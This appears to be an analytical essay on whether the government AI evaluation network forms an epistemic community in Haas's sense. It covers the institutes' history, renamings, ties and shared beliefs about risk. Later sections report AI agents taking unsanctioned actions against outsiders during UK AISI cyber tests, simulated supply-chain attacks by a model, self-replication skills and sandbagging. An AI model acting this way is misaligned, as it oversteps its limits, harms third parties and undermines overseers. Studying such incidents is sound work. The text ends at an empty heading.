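# Is an epistemic community forming around frontier AI evaluation?

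## What is an epistemic community, and how can one be recognized?

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem, what counts as knowledge about it and what governments should do. They influence policy because others recognize their expertise. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states sometimes coordinate their policies on technical questions, such as nuclear arms control and protecting the ozone layer, when power and existing interests alone would not predict it.

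Since 2023, about ten governments have set up bodies to test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These bodies now belong to an international network. The people in them are experts who confer across borders and advise their governments. The same is true of people on many intergovernmental committees, so these traits are not enough to show whether the experts testing AI form an epistemic community.

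Whether a group is an epistemic community or a committee of officials affects how much one should expect of it. A committee of officials carries out what its governments already want, and its work changes or stops when they want something else. An epistemic community can change what governments want, because ministers who do not understand a problem need someone to explain it before they can work out where their country's interest lies.

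### The definition and its four criteria

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), whose *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized competence in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in that domain. Members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists or meet formally, but they must have four things in common.

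Haas's first criterion is that members share principled beliefs, which are values that give them a reason to act. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) cites a study of Protestant leaders in South Africa, whose shared commitment to equality motivated their part in ending apartheid.

Members also share causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how policy would change the outcome. Until the late 1890s scientists could not agree whether cholera came from a microbe or from foul vapors. Once they settled on the microbe, as Cross recounts, governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

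Members of an epistemic community also share validity criteria, the standards by which they decide whether a finding in their field counts as knowledge. They apply these standards even when they would have preferred another answer. Haas mentions a Catholic priest, trained in carbon dating, who offered evidence against the claim that the Shroud of Turin was Christ's.

The last criterion is a policy project, which Haas calls a "common policy enterprise". It consists of practices and aims to which members apply their expertise, believing that people will benefit. Cross takes an example from the 1992 special issue. Governments did not at first speak of services, such as banking or insurance, as part of trade, and they thought liberalizing them was risky. A group of services experts convinced them to include services in the world trade talks.

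The four criteria do not require the experts to be right. Haas holds that a community supplies consensual knowledge, meaning beliefs its members have accepted by their own tests, and that these beliefs may later prove false. To find out whether a community exists, one therefore has to establish what its members agree on and by what standards, but not whether their conclusions are true.

### From uncertainty to institutions

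Haas's explanation of how experts gain influence starts from the uncertainty a government faces when the success of its policy depends heavily on what other states choose, or when an action may have many consequences that anyone can estimate only in part. The government then needs an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from intervening in it, because raw data and guesses about other states' intentions will not help much.

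Governments do not always notice that they need advice. Haas thinks it often takes a crisis to make them seek it, though experts sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that makes the news. Uncertainty also weakens the usual influence of power politics, because leaders who do not understand an issue have trouble telling who their allies are or which position would help them keep office. Established procedures may also stop working.

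The experts then interpret the problem by explaining its causes, its links to other issues and the likely results of each option, and they help to draft policy. They may redefine a state's interest themselves, or point out features of the problem that lead ministers to redefine it. They also rule out some options, and ministers choose from those that remain.

Haas allows that some governments seek advice to justify a decision they have already made and to have someone share the blame if it goes wrong. Among the contributors to the special issue, those who drew on organization theory expected leaders to defer to credible technical advice, while those who drew on the literature on politics expected leaders to defer only when the advice served goals they already had. Haas adds that experts whom a government calls in for political reasons may still steer policy toward goals the government never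 had in mind.

Finally, the interpretation becomes established in institutions. Members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and the officials they have persuaded spread the ideas to other states. Adler and Haas (1992) concluded in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* that the influence of such communities persists mainly through the institutions they help create. Cooperation can then continue even after the powerful states that pushed for it can no longer compel it.

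According to Haas, how far states act on experts' preferences still depends strongly on the international distribution of power. He adds that governments tend to decide on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions.

### Interest groups, professions and bureaucracies

To distinguish epistemic communities from other knowledgeable groups that try to influence policy, Haas asks whether members share principled beliefs, or values, and whether they share causal beliefs. Members of an interest group or social movement share values but not causal beliefs, while members of a discipline or profession share causal beliefs but not values. Members of a legislature or government agency need not share either. Only an epistemic community has both, along with an agreed body of knowledge and a policy project.

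The theory's sharpest test for telling an epistemic community from an interest group is how members respond to findings that undermine their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on, since its aim never depended on the findings. According to *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop's (2011) survey of the research, members first try to settle a serious challenge to their causal beliefs by their validity criteria, and they withhold advice if they cannot. In Haas's example of whaling regulation, the cetologists (scientists who study whales) were the epistemic community. The managers of whaling firms had an economic interest to defend, and the environmentalists were an issue-based lobbying coalition.

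This test is hard to apply because it requires an episode in which strong contrary evidence appeared and members had something to lose by admitting it. If no such evidence has appeared, the fact that experts have never withdrawn their advice doesn't show whether they pass the test.

Economists as a whole are a profession, not an epistemic community. They share training and methods but no common view of what the economy is for, and their ethical standards come from a professional code. A subgroup such as the Keynesians, who systematically contribute to projects that reflect their own views, may be an epistemic community. In any technical field, shared journals and tools show that a discipline exists, but not whether some of its members want the same thing from governments.

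According to Haas, bureaucracies operate largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may hold government posts and use the leverage these provide, but their shared beliefs should offset the pressure to tell superiors what they want to hear or to say what would advance a career. The most useful evidence is therefore advice that went against the interests of the adviser or the agency, because when experts recommend what their employer already favored, an observer can't tell whether they are acting from conviction or obedience.

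### Strong and weak communities

Haas's criteria lend themselves to a yes-or-no judgment about whether a group is an epistemic community. Cross argues that epistemic communities "can be strong or weak", depending on their internal cohesion, which grows out of professionalism. She would measure it by how members were selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. No single item is necessary, and she sets no minimum score. An example of strong cohesion is the committee of generals and admirals who represent the European Union's member states in Brussels. When a government sends its representative firm instructions that would break an existing consensus, the representative will often stay away and send a deputy to read them out.

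Cross also drops the idea that experts must wait for a crisis. She sees uncertainty as normal in international affairs, so an existing community is probably always at work, and a group that wants to be heard in a crisis may have to earn its standing beforehand.

For recognizing a community in practice, Cross (2015), in *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, a study of two European Union security agencies whose experts did not form one, offers three indications:

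- The group acts as more than the sum of its parts. It goes beyond its formal mandate and persuades others of initiatives that were not previously on the table.
- Its members have had professional contact before, through past jobs or posts, or they meet informally outside work.
- They hold to a culture and professional norms that do not depend on the bureaucracy that employs them. They reach agreement more readily than similar bodies do, and the result is more than the lowest common denominator.

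Cross's indications are easier to observe than beliefs, but they are also less specific to epistemic communities. Cross notes that groups of other kinds can exceed their mandate, and old colleagues who enjoy each other's company may agree on nothing of substance. She also suggests that strong social ties can help a community get past initial disagreements about substance. This is hard to reconcile with Dunlop's reading of Haas, in which a community cannot do without causal beliefs and validity criteria, because a group that lacks them has no authoritative advice to give. It seems best to use Haas's criteria to decide whether a group is an epistemic community at all, and Cross's indications to judge how strong it is and to tell a weak one from an ordinary committee.

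### Three rival labels

A group of experts that fails these tests may still fit one of three other concepts, which describe officials who cooperate on a technical subject.

A transgovernmental network consists of officials of different states who deal directly with their counterparts, whether or not they share beliefs. In the version made familiar by the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, judges cite one another's cases and regulators share good practice so that each can do a better job at home. Cross uses this domestic purpose to distinguish such networks from epistemic communities, whose members want outcomes that benefit people beyond their own nation. Haas instead asks where the officials' interests come from. Officials who leave a post will lose the interests that came with it but will probably keep those they already had. Haas also reports that earlier studies found that the links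 between officials weakened as an issue became politically important and senior leaders took it over.

"Community of practice" is a wider term than "epistemic community". The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Vincent Pouliot apply it to people who engage in the same patterned, meaningful activity, from diplomacy to everyday professional routine. Cross objects to including epistemic communities in this category. People can share a practice without noticing it, and without wanting the same policy or ever deliberating together. Engineers in several countries who run the same procedure, compare notes and improve it would qualify as a community of practice even if they had no common view of what the procedure is for.

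The closest rival concept is the instrument constituency, a group that forms around a policy tool. Voß and Simons developed it in *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation* (2014) from the history of emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute. As the tool spread, it created work for researchers, consultants and administrators. Such people make their living from the tool, and they also "live for the instrument", as Voß and Simons write in a chapter titled *Instrument constituencies*.

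*Instrument constituencies and public policy-making* (Béland, Howlett and Mukherjee, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of group. Epistemic communities define problems, instrument constituencies promote tools, and advocacy coalitions fight the political battle over which definition and which tool will prevail. In climate policy, experts who work out the nature of the threat would belong to the first group and champions of tradable permits to the second. Haas's theory separates these roles less sharply. It makes a policy project part of the definition of an epistemic community, and its experts on whaling and ozone proposed specific measures, so promoting a tool cannot by itself disqualify a group from being an epistemic community.

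Whether the problem or the tool came first can help distinguish an epistemic community from an instrument constituency. Piross (2024), in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, reviewed 17 case studies to see which kinds of evidence distinguish an instrument constituency from other groups. Much of what those studies report would fit several kinds of group. Piross concludes that the most distinctive signs are solutions that are not tied to any particular problem, and promoters who stay active across the whole policy process. One practical danger is an oversupply of the tool, since experts who spend their careers on it may give little attention to alternatives. The possibility of an instrument constituency deserves particular attention in AI because evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be prevented from doing, is itself a tool.

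### Objections to the theory

Critics have complained that the theory identifies epistemic communities by circular reasoning. An observer sees governments converge on a policy, finds the experts who favored it, calls them a community, and then cites the community to explain the policy. Demortain (2017), in *Experts and the production of international policy knowledge*, argues that experts are called a community either because the analyst imposes the label or because the experts themselves have worked to look united.

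Demortain's case is a food-safety method called Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point, in which a producer identifies where contamination could enter and controls those points. The idea developed between about 1969 and 1993 in firms such as Pillsbury and Nestlé, in scientific think tanks, among national regulators and at the World Health Organization. The veterinarians and microbiologists who promoted it called themselves a "mafia", but they rarely met as a whole and came to see themselves as a group only while the standard was spreading. Meanwhile, the World Health Organization chose which experts to consult, recruited some of their friends and pressed national governments to listen to the same people. In Demortain's account, the experts became a community through the concept's development and spread at least as much as they produced the concept as a community.

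Haas asked researchers to establish members' beliefs from early publications, testimony, speeches and interviews, to trace what the members then did, and to compare countries where they were active with countries where they were not. A record of shared beliefs that predates the policy avoids the circularity. Few researchers have done this work. Dunlop found 638 works that cite Haas's article, but reports that scholars rarely identify a community by the four criteria and more often use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice. Demortain's case still partly holds, because some communities may form only as their first policy takes shape. Such a group can still influence the next policy, though, and dated evidence would show that too.

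Groups that governments assemble themselves raise a related worry. Dunlop distinguishes "evolutionary" communities, which develop in the research world and answer a call for advice, from "governmental" ones, whose members are picked by decision-makers to justify or work out a policy already chosen. One of her examples is the committee on European monetary union chaired by Jacques Delors, where political leaders had set the goal and the experts supplied the means. Cross replies that a group's origins have little bearing on how it behaves once its members have come together. That seems right about whether a community can develop but less convincing about what it can then do, because a government that picks the experts and sets the goal has already limited how far they can change its mind.

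The second major objection is that experts' influence is hard to separate from that of power. Ronald Krebs, whose criticisms Cross summarizes, doubts that leaders consult experts on basic questions of international politics, and suspects that experts may reflect the culture and strategic interests of their own countries. There is some evidence for this suspicion. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe which found that national context and position on the left–right spectrum both affected their policy preferences. James Sebenius, a specialist in negotiation, argued in the 1992 special issue that experts succeed by bargaining to turn a "natural coalition" of people who agree with them into a winning one. If so, their success may depend less on their knowledge than on their allies.

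Defenders answer that careful tracing can show whether an idea reached ministers from the experts or from somewhere else, and that one can ask which credible alternatives governments would have pursued without the experts. Dunlop also argues that international coordination is the greatest effect experts can have, and that a fairer measure of their influence is what decision-makers learned from them. These answers help, but they do not resolve cases where the experts' advice matches what the strongest state wants, because only disagreement between the two shows which one governments follow. The objection bears only on influence, and an epistemic community can exist without influence because none of the four criteria requires success.

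Demortain also contends that expertise is more diffuse than the model allows. The people who matter in international policy move between universities, companies, regulators and advisory bodies, and their knowledge develops through those exchanges. On this view, no bounded group first produces knowledge and then delivers it to officials. Cross offers a partial answer, borrowed from the 1992 study of trade in services, that membership depends on what people say, wherever they work. That study described a two-tier community that included journalists, lawyers, officials and industry specialists as well as academics. Haas likewise proposed drawing the boundary by belief, for instance by checking whether experts' models contain the same key variables and equations. This approach can include people with mixed careers. But as the membership widens, an observer has to do more to show that all members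 share the beliefs, and finding the same few names on every committee becomes weaker evidence of a community.

### What would count as evidence

The table below turns these criteria and distinctions into tests. A group that fails the test for causal beliefs or the test for validity criteria is not an epistemic community, however friendly or active its members are. The tests for mandate, contact and norms mainly show how strong a community is, and the test for problem and tool distinguishes an epistemic community from an instrument constituency.

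| Test | Evidence that would pass it | Evidence that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs | Members give the same value-based reasons for their work, in statements that predate their posts | Reasons differ by country or change with each government |
| Causal beliefs | Members trace the problem to the same sources and expect the same measures to reduce it | Members agree on wording but hold rival accounts of the cause |
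| Validity criteria | Members accept and reject the same findings on the same grounds | A result that some treat as proof has no weight for others |
| Policy project | Members press for the same practices in several countries | Cooperation stops at the exchange of information |
| Withdrawal | Members retract or suspend advice when evidence undercuts it | Advice stays the same whatever the evidence |
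| Acting beyond the mandate | The group wins support for proposals that no government requested | Its output matches its instructions |
| Prior contact | Members share training, earlier jobs or informal meetings | Members meet only as delegates |
| Norms independent of the employer | Members keep to common standards against an employer's wishes, or after leaving | Positions change with the employer |
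| Problem before tool | Members replace a method that does not help with the problem | Members carry one method from problem to problem |

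## Who are the government AI evaluators, and how are they connected?

Who the experts testing AI for governments are, and how much contact they have with each other, partly determines whether they share beliefs. Nine countries and the European Union make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The bodies representing them include a British institute that began as a small taskforce, a US standards center and a European regulator.

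### From access to report

Government evaluators seek to test models before release because it is late to fix a serious flaw afterward. A developer's permission for an outside body to do this is called pre-deployment access. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, planned from the outset to test models both before and after release. In its first year, it focused on systems likely to match or exceed the best models then available.

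Evaluators decide which dangers to look for. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, models' ability to act as agents (carrying out a series of steps without supervision) and how well each model's safeguards held up.

Many tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one called DualChem, which Scale AI developed under a research agreement with the US center. Its 600 questions cover realistic chemistry problems whose answers could help either a harmless or a harmful project. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. A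 government learns from such a test both how much a model knows and how readily it shares that knowledge.

A model may score low only because the evaluators set the test up badly, so they adjust the prompts, tools and settings to measure what the model can do, which is called capability elicitation. They also read the records of individual runs, because an agent may pass by a trick or fail because of a software fault. The AI Security Institute has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

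After testing, the evaluators report to the developer and their own government, and sometimes to the public, though the public sees little of this work. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, UK AISI had tested 22 models but had published only two detailed evaluations. Developers increasingly rely on outside tests to judge whether a model is safe to release, yet they usually give the testers limited access, technical information and time.

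### From a British taskforce to a network of ten

Britain announced a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in a progress report for the AI Security Institute (2024) that the responsible ministry employed one AI researcher when he arrived that June. The government launched the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

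The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could make effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better, and that the institute's evidence would provide a basis for "technically grounded international governance". This argument resembles Haas's explanation of why governments turn to experts, except that the UK government was also creating the group it would consult.

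The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Other governments followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 a group of them agreed to link their institutes. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by the think tank CFG later that year, found that the agreement committed members to promoting the "safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI" but left each to interpret what that meant. Germany and Italy joined the agreement but are not separate members of the Network today, while Kenya, which does not appear in the survey, is a member.

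The US departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, where they changed the Network's name and the UK became its coordinator. In July 2026 they met with company leaders and civil society organizations in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's members plan to work next on practices for testing agents.

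The table below lists the ten members. A dash marks a detail that CFG's survey did not cover.

| Member | Body | Legal powers over developers | Staff or budget, with year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | — | — |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | — | C$50 million for 2024–2029 |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act | €46.5 million to set up (2024) |
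| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | None for an earlier center (2024) | Unclear for an earlier center (2024) |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | None (2024) | Unclear (2024) |
| Kenya | The Network's announcements name no body | — | — |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | None (2024) | S$50 million to set up its parent center (2022) |
| South Korea | Korea's AI Safety Institute | — | — |
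| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | None; developers cooperate voluntarily (2024) | Over £100 million initially; over 30 technical researchers (2024) |
| United States | CAISI, since 2026 officially CAISSI | None; voluntary agreements (2026) | $10 million for 2024/25 |

The budget figures are old and mix set-up grants with annual and multi-year funding, so they allow only a rough comparison. Still, the members started with very different amounts of funding. The British institute's initial funding was about ten times what its US counterpart received for a year.

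The EU's AI Office was the only body in CFG's survey with regulatory powers, and CFG concluded that it was not really an AI safety institute. More than 104 days after its launch, it had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, whereas the British taskforce had published a progress report and recruited prominent researchers within 81 days. That comparison covers only the AI Office's first months, but the difference in legal position has lasted longer. An evaluator that can't compel a company to hand over a model needs the company's goodwill, and a regulator that may later penalize the company will find that goodwill harder to keep.

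### Four changes of name

UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on February 14, 2025. The government's announcement, titled "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change", presented the change as a focus on risks with security implications.

A few months later, on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The statement, listed under the US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* heading, described the new center as "pro-innovation, pro-science" and stressed AI's promise for economic and national security. The center stayed within NIST, which told its advisers that CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

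The International Network of AI Safety Institutes took its present name in December 2025. The UK government said the change reflected the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement and evaluation to keep pace with the technology. By then, the two members that had done most to start the Network had dropped "safety" from their own names, though Singapore and Canada have kept it in theirs.

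The fourth change is harder to date. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page confirms the US center's new name but gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. The most likely cause is an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that it made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents. The new name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

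Trump says he uses the new term, "superintelligence", because it is "much more accurate", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Developers usually reserve the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Some federal agencies still write "AI".

The second US renaming seems to have changed less than the first. In 2026, NIST described the center's main task in the same words as in 2025, except that "SI" replaced "AI". The 2025 renaming came with a new description of whom the center was for. We can't infer much about the staff's beliefs from either renaming, since politicians chose the names.

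### Working ties

The best-documented tie between the members is their joint writing. In February 2026 the Network published a list of evaluation practices and open questions, and by the Seoul meeting it had completed its first best practice document. Three members also each took on one open question. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems rather than the models inside them, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritize when time and money are short. Members had to agree on an agenda to divide the work this way, so they were doing more than exchanging news.

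Some members also test models together. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test by the British and US institutes before they were renamed, and a later joint project by UK AISI and CAISI. No link as old or as close is on record between, say, Kenya and Australia, so shared membership of the Network doesn't mean that all ten members are equally connected.

Britain is officially the coordinator, but the role sounds modest. When the government announced it, it spoke of helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement and mentioned no authority over other members' methods. UK AISI's influence probably comes more from its staff and software than from this role.

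There may have been more meetings than the three in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul, since the UK government called the San Diego meeting the "latest round of talks". The San Diego and Seoul meetings took place alongside two of the field's main research conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning respectively. Evaluators who attend these conferences can talk to academics, company researchers and one another outside the official sessions. Cross would count such informal contact as a sign of a community. It seems likely that this contact happens, but the announcements record only the formal meetings.

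UK AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. In Seoul, it also presented its Engineering Playbook, a newly released evaluation resource, to the other members of the Network. This doesn't show how many members use these tools for their own work, and the Network's accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings do not mention Inspect. If most members ran their tests on the same framework, they would share many small decisions about how to prompt a model and record its answers, perhaps without ever having debated them. That would make them more clearly a community of practice than an epistemic community.

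There is good evidence that staff move from companies and universities into the institutes, but much less that they move between institutes. UK AISI's early leaders included Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, and the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. The US institute hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Irving and Christiano had written *AI safety via debate* together in 2018, with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. So senior researchers at the two leading institutes had worked together before either institute existed, which is the kind of prior contact Cross looks for. But one pair of co-authors can't represent all ten members, and this kind of tie lasts only as long as the people stay.

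Leaders of the US center often have not stayed. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Foreign colleagues who had built relationships with the center's leaders would have had to build new ones.

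### Do others recognize their expertise?

Members of an epistemic community must be recognized as competent, and at least three groups judge the competence of AI evaluators: other researchers, the developers whose models they test, and officials elsewhere in government.

Of the government evaluators, UK AISI has the strongest claim to credibility among researchers. Early in 2024 it said its two dozen researchers had more than 165 years of combined experience, and its research directors had established reputations before they joined. Years of experience are a crude measure, however. UK AISI publishes few of its evaluations in detail, which gives outside scientists little to check, so its reputation depends heavily on its staff and on the tools and research it releases.

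Developers have shown some respect for UK AISI's work. A few told CFG in 2024 that they had chosen to work with it because it did the best work, not because it came first. CFG called this evidence anecdotal, and companies have reasons to praise a government body that tests their products. In the United States, Scale AI's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government brought knowledge of the risks to their partnership and chose chemistry as its first subject. The compliment also served Scale's interests, since the company sells testing services and Fenkell added that it could repeat the exercise in any field the government wanted. Better evidence would be a developer delaying a release or rebuilding a safeguard because of a government evaluator's findings.

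CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. This is a useful form of recognition because another agency is relying on CAISI's judgment, although the agreement concerns which systems to buy and not what AI policy should be.

UK AISI's reputation faced a harder test in July 2026, when the institute discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against people outside the test during its cybersecurity evaluations. It published an incident report, which the British press covered in early August, including Civil Service World in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). The actions caused no real-world harm, but they revealed a serious gap in the safeguards of an institute whose work includes examining other organizations' safeguards.

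The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. The country's National Cyber Security Centre helped. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. Three weeks later, the institute published a second study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), on why the models had behaved as they did. Anthropic, which had developed one of the models, carried out its own analysis.

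The disclosure alone is fairly weak evidence of scientific norms, because the incident involved outsiders and would have been hard to keep quiet. The institute's wider response is stronger evidence, because it gave up some of its most valuable work for about two months and published more about its own failure than it usually does about the models it tests. This comes close to the test of withdrawal, in which members of an epistemic community suspend their advice when evidence undercuts it. But UK AISI suspended a procedure because it was unsafe, and did not have to reconsider whether such tests show what governments need to know.

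## Do the evaluators share beliefs about risk and what testing does?

Haas's first two criteria are shared principled beliefs and shared causal beliefs. For AI evaluators, the causal beliefs form two chains, one about how capabilities lead to harm and the other about how testing leads to safer decisions. In the first, a model can do something dangerous, someone gets it to do so (or it does so unprompted), and people suffer. In the second, a test shows what the model can do, someone with the power to act learns the result, and what they do reduces the danger.

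An expert can share the field's beliefs about risk but reject its beliefs about what testing does, or the reverse. A biologist might expect chatbots to help terrorists but doubt that any test could show this in time. An engineer might value tests because they make products more reliable, but consider catastrophe far-fetched. Both could approve the same test, so agreement to run tests doesn't show that evaluators share causal beliefs.

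### Why the members say they test

When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024, its members described themselves in its *Mission statement* (2024) as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety. They also issued the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which the European Commission says the EU AI Office coordinated with Britain. In it, they ask assessors to consider both how to avoid real-world harms and how AI might help with global problems. Almost any government could endorse these values.

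By February 2026 the stated reasons had changed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says countries need shared ways to understand AI systems to "build trust and support confident adoption". The US version, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), came out a day later. It says CAISI is taking part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and it promises that the center will keep advocating for US interests.

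CAISI's stated aims put the nation first, which is not what Cross expects of an epistemic community, although these aims are compatible with preventing harm and every government body serves a national interest to some extent. The US reasons for testing also changed after a new administration took office, which counts against a shared principled belief. This evidence is stronger for the institutions than for their staff, because political leaders set the mandates. A researcher who joined to prevent catastrophes may still have that goal, even if the mandate no longer mentions catastrophes.

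### From capability to harm

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. UK AISI argues that models now offer knowledge of biology and chemistry that once took years of training, which is eroding some of the barriers that kept risky research to specialists. In cybersecurity, the length of the tasks that models could finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

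CAISI seems to hold similar beliefs about misuse. Its partnership with Scale AI began with chemistry, a subject the government chose, and in July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two institutes would be unlikely to share this work unless both thought such capabilities could do damage.

The evidence is weaker for the other eight members, because the Joint Statement names no specific danger. It suggests that assessors themselves rank areas of risk by severity, likelihood and how well society could cope. The table below compares the joint texts with what the British and US institutes have said and done.

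| Concern | Joint texts of the Network | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Not named in 2024 | Tests for it regularly | Tests for it, once jointly with UK AISI in July 2026 |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Not named in 2024 | Tests for it regularly | Partnered on a chemistry benchmark |
| Loss of control | Not named in 2024 | A research priority | Absent from its stated aims in the Network |
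| Bias and discrimination | Not named, though "existing" harms count | Absent from the Trends Report's chapter on societal impacts | Absent from its stated aims in the Network |
| Languages and cultures | Tests should consider them (2026) | Has a benchmark in five languages | Joined the 2026 consensus |
| National competitiveness | Absent in 2024; "confident adoption" in 2026 | Not part of its stated mission | Central to its stated aims |

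The two institutes differ most clearly on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. UK AISI considers this risk uncertain but severe enough to track. Between 2023 and 2025, success rates on its tests of skills needed for self-replication, such as buying computing power, rose from 5% to 60%. As of December 2025, it had seen no model try to copy itself or deliberately underperform on a test without being prompted to. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. CAISI's statement of aims does not mention loss of control. Because the statement is a short press release, this is weak evidence of what CAISI's staff think, but it does show that loss of control is not among the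 reasons the US government gives for belonging to the Network.

Each institute pays little attention to bias. UK AISI's chapter on societal impacts covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure, because the institute chose effects closely tied to advances in capability. When the Network launched, it announced more than $11 million for research on a different harm, synthetic content such as AI-generated images and audio, according to NIST's fact sheet.

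The members do share a causal claim about language. They agreed in 2026 that a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use it, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might grant it in Swahili. Paying for tests in dozens of languages is harder than agreeing that tests should consider these differences.

The beliefs of the EU, Singapore, Japan and Kenya are harder to determine. The EU AI Office coordinated the Joint Statement, so the statement's requirement that any risk estimate map to a potential real-world impact probably reflects the office's own thinking. Singapore's institute chose to write for the Network about testing complete AI systems, which suggests it thinks part of the risk comes from the product built around a model. Japan and Kenya put their names to the joint texts, but that shows only what they were willing to accept.

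A more basic disagreement emerged from the San Diego meeting in December 2025. Before testing, some evaluators write down a "risk model", a theory of how the capability they measure could lead to real-world harm. Members and companies discussed whether evaluations should use such models and left the question open, partly because some tests, such as public benchmarks, do not try to measure risk. That is a fair reason not to require a risk model for every test. But the 2024 statement had tied assessments to real-world harm, and the group cannot be said to share a theory of harm when it has yet to decide whether its tests need one.

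Experts outside the institutes also agree broadly on what the risks are, but less clearly on how likely they are. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, first appeared in interim form in 2024, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and UK AISI as coordinator. More than 100 independent experts guided the second edition, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Over 30 countries and international organizations had nominated them. The experts endorsed a common list of risks, from cyber misuse to reliability failures, and a call for policy based on evidence. This shows that many experts outside the institutes share the evaluators' concerns. It is weaker evidence that they agree on how likely each harm is, since contributors can rate a risk very differently and still agree to list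 it.

Some experts have estimated how much AI capabilities would raise biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the estimate rose to 1.5%. So the typical specialist thought these capabilities would greatly increase the risk, but that most of the obstacles to causing an epidemic would remain.

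### From a test result to a safer decision

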